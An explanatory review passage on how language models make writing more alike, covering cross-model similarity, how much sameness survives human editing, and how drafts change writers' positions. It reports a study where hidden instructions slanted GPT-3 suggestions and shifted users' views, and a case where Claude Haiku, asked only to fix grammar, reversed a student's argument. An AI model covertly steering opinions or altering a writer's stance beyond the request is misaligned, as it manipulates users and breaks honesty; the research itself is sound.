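The models may also be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models that 12 companies and laboratories released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the distance (1 minus the similarity) between answers from different companies' models. On a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object, such as a shoe, the distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the second trend is weak, but its direction stayed the same however the researchers resampled the models.

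Nobody outside the AI companies can say exactly why their models produce similar text, because the companies keep their training data secret. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may learn from overlapping collections of text, or from text that other models generated. Shared human sources alone would explain much of the similarity. In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, three separately developed models with no post-training all compared doubt most often to a shadow and language most often to a bridge. Two compared time most often to a thief, and one to a river.

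### What generated prose has in common

The resemblance extends to grammar. In the main study, published in *PNAS* in 2025 and summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues had six models read 500 words of human writing and continue it for another 500. They then counted 66 features of grammar and style. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "allowing us to start on Tuesday" in "The valve arrived early, allowing us to start on Tuesday", two to five times as often as people did. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "cooperation" in the last line of the generated notice about the water. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

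Compared with essays people wrote themselves, essays written with a model had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a wider range of words and phrases than models do. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its generated texts and 870 times in its human ones.

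Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and tracked 13 features of style. On every feature, all three models shifted the stories in the same direction. The rewrites had fewer contractions, fewer uses of "I" and "my", and longer words. Their vocabulary was more varied, which seems to contradict the finding about a smaller stock of words. Both can be true if a model avoids repeating a word within one text but uses the same words again in the next. A writer looking at a single draft would then see a rich vocabulary.

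These features are tendencies and don't reliably show whether a model wrote a text. In scientific writing, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more negations and fewer dates in model-written passages, but a statistical test built on such features scored only 0.65, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Models also differ from one another. A program trained on Reinhart and colleagues' features had to choose which of six models or one group of people had written a text, and it was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

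Generated stories resemble one another in plot as well as style. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write stories from 44 prompts taken from a Reddit forum for amateur short fiction. Readers saw one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story and one of the others came from two different models, and the third from a person, readers chose the other model's story 91% of the time.

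When readers were given a story by a person and asked which of two others was closer to it, they chose a model's story over a second person's in 16 of 22 judgements. The sample is tiny, but software found the same tendency across thousands of comparisons. Thennal and Hatzel attribute this to leading models writing something close to the average story. If two people's stories sit at 0 and 10 on some scale, a story at 5 is nearer to each of them than they are to each other. A draft like that can seem a perfectly good response to the prompt, and the lack of variety shows only when several drafts are compared.

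### What has been tried

The simplest way to get more varied drafts is to ask for more than one version. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. They reason that a model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical one, while a model asked for a range will most likely give a varied list. With models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking directly, and human ratings rose by about a quarter.

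Asking for probabilities may not help much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers to a question, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the correct ones with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. Those were questions with lists of answers, not requests for prose, but a writer can reasonably skip the probabilities and ask for five versions. Five versions take longer to read, and if writers share the raters' taste for typical text, many will pick the most typical of the five, which undoes part of the gain.

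Another approach is to change the wording of the request. Schaeffer and colleagues told their 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and one measure of the variety in their metaphors more than tripled. The estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance, so much of the extra variety may lie in the phrasing. They did not test whether the metaphors got better or worse. Thennal and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories and told it to write something as different as possible. The new stories were still much closer to one another than to human ones. Changing the temperature didn't help either, except in a model that had been through instruction tuning but not preference training.

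More specific instructions can make drafts more varied in some respects but not others. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays on two set topics, using three prompts. The revisions removed 70% to 78% of the variation in how the essays tied their points together, but increased the variation in the range of perspectives they covered. Specific prompts also increased the variation in the depth of their arguments. Here too, a model did the measuring, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

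A writer can also ask the model to imitate them. Van Nuenen's instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes in style by about a third, but the changes all still went in the same direction. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that six models each kept a recognisable style of their own when imitating individual reviewers. Switching to another model adds more variety than asking the same one again, as Davey and colleagues' scores of 0.75 and 0.86 show, but less than asking another person.

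Further training can change how likely a model is to produce each output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training a model on chosen examples can bring the variety of its output closer to theirs, whether it started out too uniform or too varied. But the examples have to outweigh the model's existing tendencies. When Fortier and colleagues included one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich among about a thousand training examples, the model kept comparing time to a river. It picked up an unlikely metaphor only when the examples included five to seven copies of it.

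Developers can also change what preference training rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes a method that keeps good but rare replies in the training data and another that gives extra weight to unusual ones. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can't apply either method and has to rely on the prompt.

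## How much of the sameness survives editing?

People who revise a generated draft usually remove much of what makes it resemble other people's drafts, but rarely all of it. In two recent sets of experiments, roughly a fifth to two-thirds of the extra similarity remained after editing. The amount depended on the task, on what the writers thought would earn them a bonus and, probably, on whether they could use the model again.

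### How researchers score similarity

The similarity scores in the last section came from embedding models, the software that represents each text as a list of numbers, or vector. Developers train these models so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cosine = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

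To get a · b, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so those two texts would count as nearly the same. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) would give 0.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) score the similarity of a group of texts by taking each text's average similarity to all the others, then averaging those figures. For example, if the similarity is 0.8 between texts A and B, 0.7 between A and C, and 0.6 between B and C, the averages are 0.75 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.65 for C, and the group's score is 0.7.

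| Text | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Group | | 0.70 |

A higher group score means less collective diversity. Suppose B's writer revises the text until its similarity to A drops to 0.5. B's average falls to 0.55 and the group's to 0.60. A's average also falls to 0.60, although A's writer has changed nothing. Because the scores depend on one another, an ordinary significance test would make the results look more certain than they are. Jo and Raghavan instead recalculated the group means leaving out one participant at a time, and estimated the uncertainty from how much the means moved.

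No embedding model is standard, and each mixes meaning and style differently. Jo and Raghavan therefore chose seven before they started, including two that respond more to style than to subject. They also used simpler measures of shared wording, such as how well the texts compress, since repeated phrases take up less space in a compressed file.

### Stories and camera pitches

Jo and Raghavan, of MIT, ran two experiments with people recruited online. In one, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera, using a few facts about the product. A random half of the writers had a chat window with GPT-5-mini beside their text. They had to send it at least one message but could ignore the reply. The other half wrote without AI. Story writers had up to five minutes to plan without AI and then 20 minutes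 to write, while pitch writers had nine minutes and no planning stage.

The researchers also varied what would earn a bonus. Half the story writers read that they were entering a competition with thousands of submissions and that only the most original would win money. The other half read that they were taking an introductory writing class and that anyone who met the standard for organisation, grammar and spelling would get the bonus. The pitch writers had a similar split, except that quality there meant accurate product information and clear writing. (In the end everyone got the same small bonus, well after they had finished.)

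Among the writers with AI, 91% in the story experiment and 83% in the pitch experiment asked for at least one complete draft. These first drafts were very alike. Many stories opened with "I woke up in" or with a narrator giving their name and briefly describing their own character. The texts people submitted were much more varied. On average, the first drafts were 43% more alike than the submissions on the embedding measures and 36% more alike on the measures of wording.

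Even so, the submissions written with AI were more alike than the unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons, covering seven embedding models, two tasks and two kinds of bonus. They were more alike in 12 of 14 comparisons when writers expected a bonus for quality, and in 7 of 14 when writers expected a bonus for originality.

To express how much of the sameness survived, Jo and Raghavan use the unassisted writers as a baseline:

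share kept = (submissions − unassisted texts) / (first drafts − unassisted texts)

Each term is a group's mean similarity. Among story writers with the quality bonus, mean similarity was 0.196 higher for first drafts than for unassisted stories, and 0.062 higher for submissions. The share of the added similarity that survived editing was therefore 0.062 / 0.196, or 32%. The table gives the same calculation for all four groups, using one popular embedding model.

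| Task and bonus | First drafts above unassisted | Submissions above unassisted | Share kept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, quality | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% (13 to 50) |
| Story, originality | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% (1 to 38) |
| Pitch, quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% (47 to 89) |
| Pitch, originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% (−3 to 42) |

Five of the other embedding models gave similar results. Pitch writers with the quality bonus kept 42% to 62% of the sameness, and the other three groups kept less than a third. The seventh model, which processes text byte by byte, mostly gave no usable figure.

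The share of the sameness that survives reflects new drafts as well as editing by hand. Some writers got a more varied text by asking for another draft with more specific instructions, and 23 of the 100 people who wrote stories with AI asked for at least three drafts. The submissions also include texts by the few who never asked for a complete draft, which makes the group look a little more varied.

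In the stories, the sameness that survived editing was mostly in features other than wording. Stories written with AI were no more alike than unassisted ones on measures of shared phrases. Jo and Raghavan take this to mean that people changed the phrasing but left more of the narrative structure and style in place. A writer can replace every word of a generated opening and still have a story that begins with someone waking up. In the pitches, some shared wording also survived, probably because a 100-word pitch that has to mention the zoom, the battery and the colours leaves little room for variety.

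### What the bonus for originality changed

Among people who wrote pitches with AI, those offered a bonus for originality produced more varied pitches than those offered a bonus for quality on six of the seven embedding measures. On the measure in the table, the originality bonus cut the extra similarity that came with AI by 74%, from 0.117 to 0.030. Stories were also more varied with the originality bonus on most measures, but those differences could be due to chance. The story experiment had half as many participants, and its open-ended task may have produced varied texts even without that bonus.

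The pitch result could partly reflect the grading rules, since the quality bonus rewarded people for repeating the product facts. But unassisted writers had the same rules, and their pitches differed by bonus on only three of the seven measures. Jo and Raghavan found that the type of bonus had a larger effect on people with AI on six measures, and the difference was clear on three. The originality bonus was also a competition for a few prizes, while anyone could earn the quality bonus, so the experiment can't show whether people wrote more varied pitches because they valued originality or because they had rivals.

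Better prompting does not seem to explain the gain in variety. Story writers with the originality bonus spent up to 50% more time on their prompts than those with the quality bonus, without a matching gain in variety. Pitch writers spent barely more time on prompts and gained a lot. Adoption, the share of the finished text that came word for word from the model, changed more. For the stories, Jo and Raghavan measured it as the share of the text in runs of ten tokens that also appeared in the model's replies, leaving out anything the writer had typed in the prompt first. For the shorter pitches, they used runs of three. The median pitch had an adoption of 0.87 with the quality bonus and 0.67 with the originality bonus.

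Most writers kept either a great deal of the model's text or very little. The half of story writers who kept less produced stories about as varied as the unassisted ones, while the half who kept more produced stories that were much more alike. The writers who kept less had still used the AI. They sent it just under three messages on average and were more likely than those who kept more to ask for a full draft. This comparison can't show that keeping less text made the stories more varied, because the writers chose how much to keep. Someone with a strong idea for a story might both reject the draft and write something unusual.

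People with more experience of AI kept more of its text. The half of story writers who kept the most rated their experience of writing with AI at 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.26 for the other half. Among pitch writers, the figures were 2.14 and 1.68. Jo and Raghavan read the prompts and found that experienced users' requests were no more sophisticated. Experience may lead people to trust the model more, or people who dislike AI may both use it less and keep less of its text. One novelist among those who kept less objected to using AI for creative writing at all.

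Texts written for the originality bonus scored somewhat lower on quality, while access to AI raised scores under both bonuses. A model, GPT-6 Luna, graded every text against the quality criteria, and a person who graded 40 of the stories as a check came within a point of the model on 39 of them. Lower quality doesn't explain all the extra variety, because among pitches with the same grade, those from the originality group were still more varied at every grade from 5 to 8, the highest possible. The same was true of stories at the two most common grades.

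Jo and Raghavan registered their comparisons of the submitted texts before collecting data. They did not register their analyses of first drafts, adoption, experience or quality in advance, so these are exploratory and better for suggesting explanations than for testing them.

In the experiment, story writers with AI took 18.6 minutes on average and those without it took 20.6, so this much revision took up most of the time the draft could have saved people who wanted a good grade or a prize.

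### Borrowed sentences and borrowed ideas

An earlier experiment suggests that the sameness comes from the model's own sentences. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays with no help or with suggestions from either GPT-3 or InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike and used a narrower range of words and points. Essays written with the original GPT-3 showed no such effect, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows what a model produces.

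Padmakumar and He separated the text people typed from the text they accepted from InstructGPT. The typed text was as varied as unassisted writing, and the loss of variety came mainly from InstructGPT's contributions. If the same is true of full drafts, a writer who replaces half the generated sentences with their own should remove a good part of the sameness. The results for low adopters in the story experiment fit this, but the people in Padmakumar and He's study were adding suggestions to an essay they were already writing. Someone who starts from a finished draft also sees the model's plan, and may write new sentences that follow it.

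Ideas from a model can make writing somewhat more alike even when the model writes none of the draft. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, another could ask for up to five, and a third had no AI. Another 600 people then rated the stories. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those written without AI, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, a measure of how well they suited the audience and how likely they were to become a publishable book.

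Stories written with access to AI ideas were more alike than unassisted ones. Doshi and Hauser scored how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores for the unassisted stories spanned 8.1 points, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The range is a rough yardstick because it depends on the two most extreme stories, but the effect looks small. It would probably be larger with full drafts, which determine much more of the final text than a three-sentence idea does.

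Novelty ratings rose even as the stories became more alike because each rater saw only six stories and judged them one at a time. A plot can still seem fresh to someone who hasn't read the three other stories that use it. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the AI ideas but the stories as a whole become less varied. The writers couldn't have noticed this from their own work either, since those with AI ideas rated their stories no differently from those without.

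### Whether the edited text sounds like its writer

Texts can differ from one another and still not sound like the people who sign them. Baumler and colleagues studied writing where sounding like yourself matters most, such as wedding vows, apologies, condolence letters and eulogies. Each participant picked six of eight tasks, wrote two of the texts alone, and for the other four edited a 150-word draft that OpenAI's o4-mini had written from their notes. They had to spend at least two minutes on each draft and could not ask for another. The analysis covers 81 people and leaves out anyone who never changed a draft or didn't finish, a rule the researchers had set in advance.

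To measure style, they compared six embedding models trained to give similar vectors to texts by the same author, and used the best one. Given one unassisted text and 81 others, only one of them by the same author, this model ranked the matching text first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. The model can detect some of an author's personal style in these short texts, but it misses a lot.

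The results are given as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. If two sets of scores average 0.50 and 0.45, with a typical spread of 0.10, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

| Finding | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Editing brought the draft closer to the writer's own unassisted texts | 0.55 (0.38 to 0.71) |
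| Editing made it less like generated text | 0.41 (0.39 to 0.44) |
| Editing lowered its score on an AI detector | 0.45 (0.35 to 0.55) |
| The edited text was still closer to generated text than to the writer's own | 1.43 (1.32 to 1.55) |
| Edited texts by different people were more alike than unassisted ones | 1.42 (1.33 to 1.51) |
| Edited texts by different people were less alike than generated drafts | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.74) |
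| The edited text was closer to other people's edited texts than to the writer's own unassisted ones | 1.14 (1.02 to 1.26) |

Editing moved each text towards its own editor's style more than towards other people's (g = 0.56), so participants weren't just making the drafts sound generally more human. But it didn't move them far. The edited texts differed from the generated drafts by g = 0.69 and from unassisted writing by g = 1.42. If these gaps were on the same scale, editing would have covered about a third of the distance from draft to unassisted writing (0.69 of 2.11). This is a rough estimate, because each gap is divided by its own spread.

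By that estimate, more sameness survived here than in Jo and Raghavan's stories. One likely reason is that Baumler and colleagues gave each person one draft and no way to ask for another. Their measure also covers only style, not whether two apologies make the same points.

Two published examples show how much the editing varied. In one, a participant edited a draft apology to a friend for shouting at her in an Italian restaurant. The participant switched to British spelling, put "(wrongly)" before an explanation of their feelings, and admitted to "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly". The edits amounted to about a third of the words, and the AI detector's score fell from almost 1 to almost 0. In the other, a participant editing wedding vows changed "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and replaced "quick wit", one of the few specific details in the vows, with "love".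 The edits amounted to about 9% of the words, and the detector's score did not change. The text also moved slightly away from the participant's own style.

Some edits went against the usual advice on removing signs of AI. Some participants cut flowery phrases, for example by changing "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man", but others added clichés of their own. Small errors and unusual punctuation also brought texts closer to the writer's unassisted style, so asking a chatbot to fix the grammar at the end may remove some of that style.

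The participants rated the edited texts as about as true to their style as the ones they had written alone (difference 0.01, −0.17 to 0.19). Their ratings agreed only weakly with the software's (correlation 0.24). When asked how they would like to write personal texts in future, 58 of the 81 preferred to edit a generated draft, 20 preferred to write alone, and 3 preferred to use the draft unedited. Those who preferred to write alone cared more about how unoriginal the drafts were, and less about efficiency, than those who preferred to edit.

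Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may overlook the model's habits because they look for famous signs, such as the word "delve" or the em dash, and accept the rest as close enough. Or the software may respond to features that have little to do with what people mean by their own voice, in which case the participants were right. Showing the texts to people who know the writer could help settle this, but the experiment had no such readers. In the earlier case of Sam, friends found GPT-4's rewrites "robotic" while Sam valued them. This suggests that readers who know the writer do notice, although Sam's rewrites were unedited.

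The study's design probably exaggerates the remaining gap somewhat. The software learned each person's style from only two unassisted texts, which came from different tasks than the edited ones, and someone may write a eulogy quite differently from an apology. The letters also used invented details and had no recipients. People may edit more carefully when the occasion is real and someone will read the letter.

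### Has published writing converged?

These experiments cover only texts that people wrote in one sitting for a researcher. Whether generated drafts have made published writing more alike also depends on how many people use them and how much they change them. Collections of real texts can show a trend, but it is hard to attribute to AI because many other things changed over the same years.

Counts of single words are the easiest evidence to find. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mak and Walasek, who found that eight words associated with ChatGPT, including "crucial", "pivotal" and "delve", became much more common in student reports between 2023 and 2024. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, reports that on Reddit, use of language models goes along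 with less variation in style and fewer clues to the writer's personality and background. These findings make it likely that people are using the models' text, but they do not show how alike the writing would have been without the models.

The longest record comes from CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026. They conclude that the prose did not become more uniform, partly because the vocabulary within each paper became more varied, with one measure rising 18.9% between the 2021–2023 papers and those of 2024–2026. But varied vocabulary within each paper is weak evidence that papers differ from one another. When van Nuenen had models rewrite personal stories, each story's vocabulary became more varied, but the stories' styles all shifted in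 the same direction.

Shared phrasing is a more direct test. For each year, Kosch and colleagues took the first 2,000 words of 25 random papers and measured the share of distinct four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of them, averaging over 60 such samples. The share was between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020 and between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025. In 2026, when authors had the most access to AI, it fell back to 0.39%. The rise was about a tenth of the earlier level and began in 2021, but the first papers that could have been written with ChatGPT were submitted in September 2023 for the 2024 conference.

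Shared phrasing is easy to measure wrongly. In an earlier version, the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice, which was mistakenly included in the text of 20 of the 25 papers. That version showed shared phrasing falling in the most recent years, but the fall disappeared when the researchers removed the notices.

The prose changed quickly, even if papers did not become much more alike. A program given only how often each paper used 157 grammatical words, such as "of" and "while", could distinguish papers from before and after 2024 with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is guesswork. The same test split at 2014 scored 0.58. A change of topic can't easily explain the result, because these words have nothing to do with a paper's subject. But the conference also nearly tripled in size and drew many new authors. Kosch and colleagues did not follow the same authors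 over time, so they cannot separate the effect of new writers from that of new tools.

Use of "delve" rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same period, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Authors may have learned to delete "delve" from their drafts, or newer models may use it less, so its decline doesn't mean that authors stopped using AI.

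### Before and after the models

Researchers can also look for convergence by testing whether a text still shows where its author comes from. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained software to predict an author's first language from the abstract of an English research paper. They tested it on 1,200 abstracts from computational linguistics, divided equally among eight groups: American and British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

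| Period | Correct guesses, first model | Correct guesses, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 73% | 72% |
| 2016 to 2022 | 65% | 63% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 63% | 59% |

The larger fall came before ChatGPT had much effect, around the time Google introduced much better machine translation in 2016. The later fall is small enough to be chance, but with 400 abstracts per period the test could easily miss a real change of a few points. Japanese authors became harder to identify, with a score that combines precision and recall falling from 0.76 to 0.46 on the first model, while the score for Chinese authors stayed at about 0.87. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use different AI models, but have no evidence of which tools any of the authors used. They also had to infer each author's first language from their name and the country of their institution.

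To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers had three models rewrite the same abstracts, with prompts ranging from light proofreading to full improvement of the English. Subject, author and year stayed the same, so the rewriting must have caused any change. On abstracts from 2015 or earlier, the first model's accuracy fell from 73% to 48% after GPT-4o had rewritten them, and to 38% after Google's Gemma 3 had. For British authors it fell from 56% to 11% with GPT-4o, and the software labelled many of the rewritten abstracts American. A full rewrite removed more signs of the authors' backgrounds than a decade of ordinary change had. Utami and Sasano call this an upper limit, since not all authors use a model, and many who do accept only some of its suggestions.

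Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini revise student essays, and the results give a similar upper limit on sameness because no student edited them. GPT-5 scored each essay from 1 to 5 on how well it tied its points together, and the researchers sorted the essays into thirds by score. The thirds averaged 2.09, 2.92 and 3.49 before revision, and 4.07, 4.09 and 4.12 after GPT-5-mini was simply asked to improve them. The gap between the weakest and strongest thirds shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05, though a teacher might welcome the gains in the weak essays.

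Scores for originality of structure moved towards the middle. The 34 essays that had scored highest fell from 2.86 to 2.05, and the 505 that had scored lowest rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Part of this would have happened anyway, since essays picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average the second time. Overall, the revised essays were more than twice as close to essays the model had written from scratch as to the students' originals.

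The effect on style can be much smaller when real students do the writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI submitted essays containing much more generated text than the control group's. Their essays scored 8% higher for quality, but length, readability and range of vocabulary barely changed. When the students later wrote without AI, the traces of generated text disappeared. These measures describe one essay at a time, so they don't show whether the essays had become more alike in structure or argument. Most of the surviving sameness in Jo and Raghavan's stories was of that kind.

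## Does the draft change what the writer says?

A generated draft can change a writer's position, the arguments and examples that support it, and the writer's voice. In 2021 a university student wrote of self-driving cars that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used Claude Haiku to revise the essay for grammar. The revision reversed the student's judgement, saying that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It still concluded that America is not ready, which no longer follows, but only until the country can introduce the cars efficiently. It also added a point about production costs and removed the words "perks" and "perhaps".

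### The position

The first large experiment on this question used a model that the researchers had deliberately slanted. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 that continued their sentences. For half of these writers, a hidden instruction told GPT-3 to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad. Another 500 people then judged which side each sentence took.

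Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Writers who received favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and those who received critical suggestions were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Part of this effect came from haste. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), people who finished in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 towards the suggestions, while those who took four to six minutes moved 0.20.

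The suggestions also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had seen favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, against 35% of the unaided writers. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the suggestions and 30% of those who disagreed found them unbalanced.

A follow-up from the same group, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, covered more divisive issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, it involved more than 2,500 people. Those who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions favored on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of them. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that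 warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the shift.

Most writers use models that nobody has slanted for an experiment. Two studies of ordinary models seem to disagree about what happens then.

In the user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them, chosen at random, a chat window with GPT-4o-mini to use as they liked. Of these, 28 generated less than 40% of their essay, including 12 who refused to generate any. The other 27 relied heavily on the model. GPT-4o then classed each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among people with no model.

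That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong view about money may be the most likely to let it write the essay. The researchers also never asked for participants' opinions beforehand, so the essays can't show that anyone wrote something more neutral than what they thought.

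*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when they wrote with AI. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote a paragraph on each of three political statements. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote its own version, based on the writer's score for agreement with the statement, their bullet points or their finished paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the generated paragraphs, mostly slightly. More than 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, then rated the paragraphs.

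The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on what the model is given. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's view, while people writing about money could paste in just the question. A model given only the question may tend to cover both sides, and a model given a stance may tend to argue it more strongly than the writer would. Neither study tested this explanation, but Röttger and colleagues found that the less a writer supplied, the more the generated text changed how readers saw the writer.

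| What the model worked from | Average change in readers' ratings (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| An agreement score | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| The writer's paragraph, to improve | 6.0 |
| The writer's paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 |

### When a model revises the writer's own text

The table suggests that people should write first and ask for revision afterwards. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tests this on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare the results with the students' own revisions.

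The models changed the essays far more than the students did. On a measure of how much the mix of words shifts, where 0 means no change, the students mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5-mini's revisions scored above 0.7. When asked for a general revision, all three models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also replaced personal experience with statistics and logical argument. The students' revisions shifted their essays slightly in many directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and in a single direction, which the researchers describe as a move towards support for self-driving cars.

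The evidence on light editing is weaker. The paper reports large changes even from "minimal" edits, but the prompt for those edits was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. The grammar prompt covered only grammar, but in the main comparison the model also received the expert's comments. Some of these concerned claims and evidence, and acting on them would have required changing the content. Without the comments, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 on one measure of meaning. With them, Gemini's edits moved the essays by 0.033 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.042.

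A plain request to fix the grammar therefore seems to change little on average. But one reversed sentence would barely change the average, and the sentence about the perks shows that a model can reverse a writer's reasoning when asked to fix grammar. The test also covers only one topic and small, inexpensive versions of the models.

### The arguments and examples

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment on social media to see how AI suggestions enter a writer's argument. They sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. Suggestions favourable to social media often concerned global connections, and critical ones often concerned addiction, bullying and loneliness. Essays written with the suggestions followed the same pattern and covered a narrower range of topics than unaided essays. The link between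 suggested and chosen topics held even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly.

This seems to conflict with Padmakumar and He's finding that the text people typed themselves stayed as varied as unassisted writing. But their assistant wasn't assigned a side, while each person in the social media experiment saw suggestions that mostly favoured one side.

Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, and replayed each session to them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted points about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". Another disagreed with a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined the topic. The researchers call this reactive writing, in which writers decide whether they agree with a suggestion instead of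 working out what they think. Someone who opens a full draft sees a complete set of arguments before thinking of any, so the effect is probably at least as strong, although these experiments used only short suggestions.

A similar change appears in peer review, which affects careers. Experts review the papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The conference forbids AI-generated reviews, but detection software classed 21% of the 2026 reviews as generated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* examines about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as human and one classed as generated, and uses a model to label the strengths and weaknesses in each review.

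Human-written reviews were 32% more likely than generated ones to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticise it, and 32% more likely to comment on whether the research was relevant. Generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work, and 84% more likely to comment on whether a method would work at a larger scale. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. The study's abstract describes this gap as a full point, but it is 0.3 points on a scale where neighbouring grades are two points apart.

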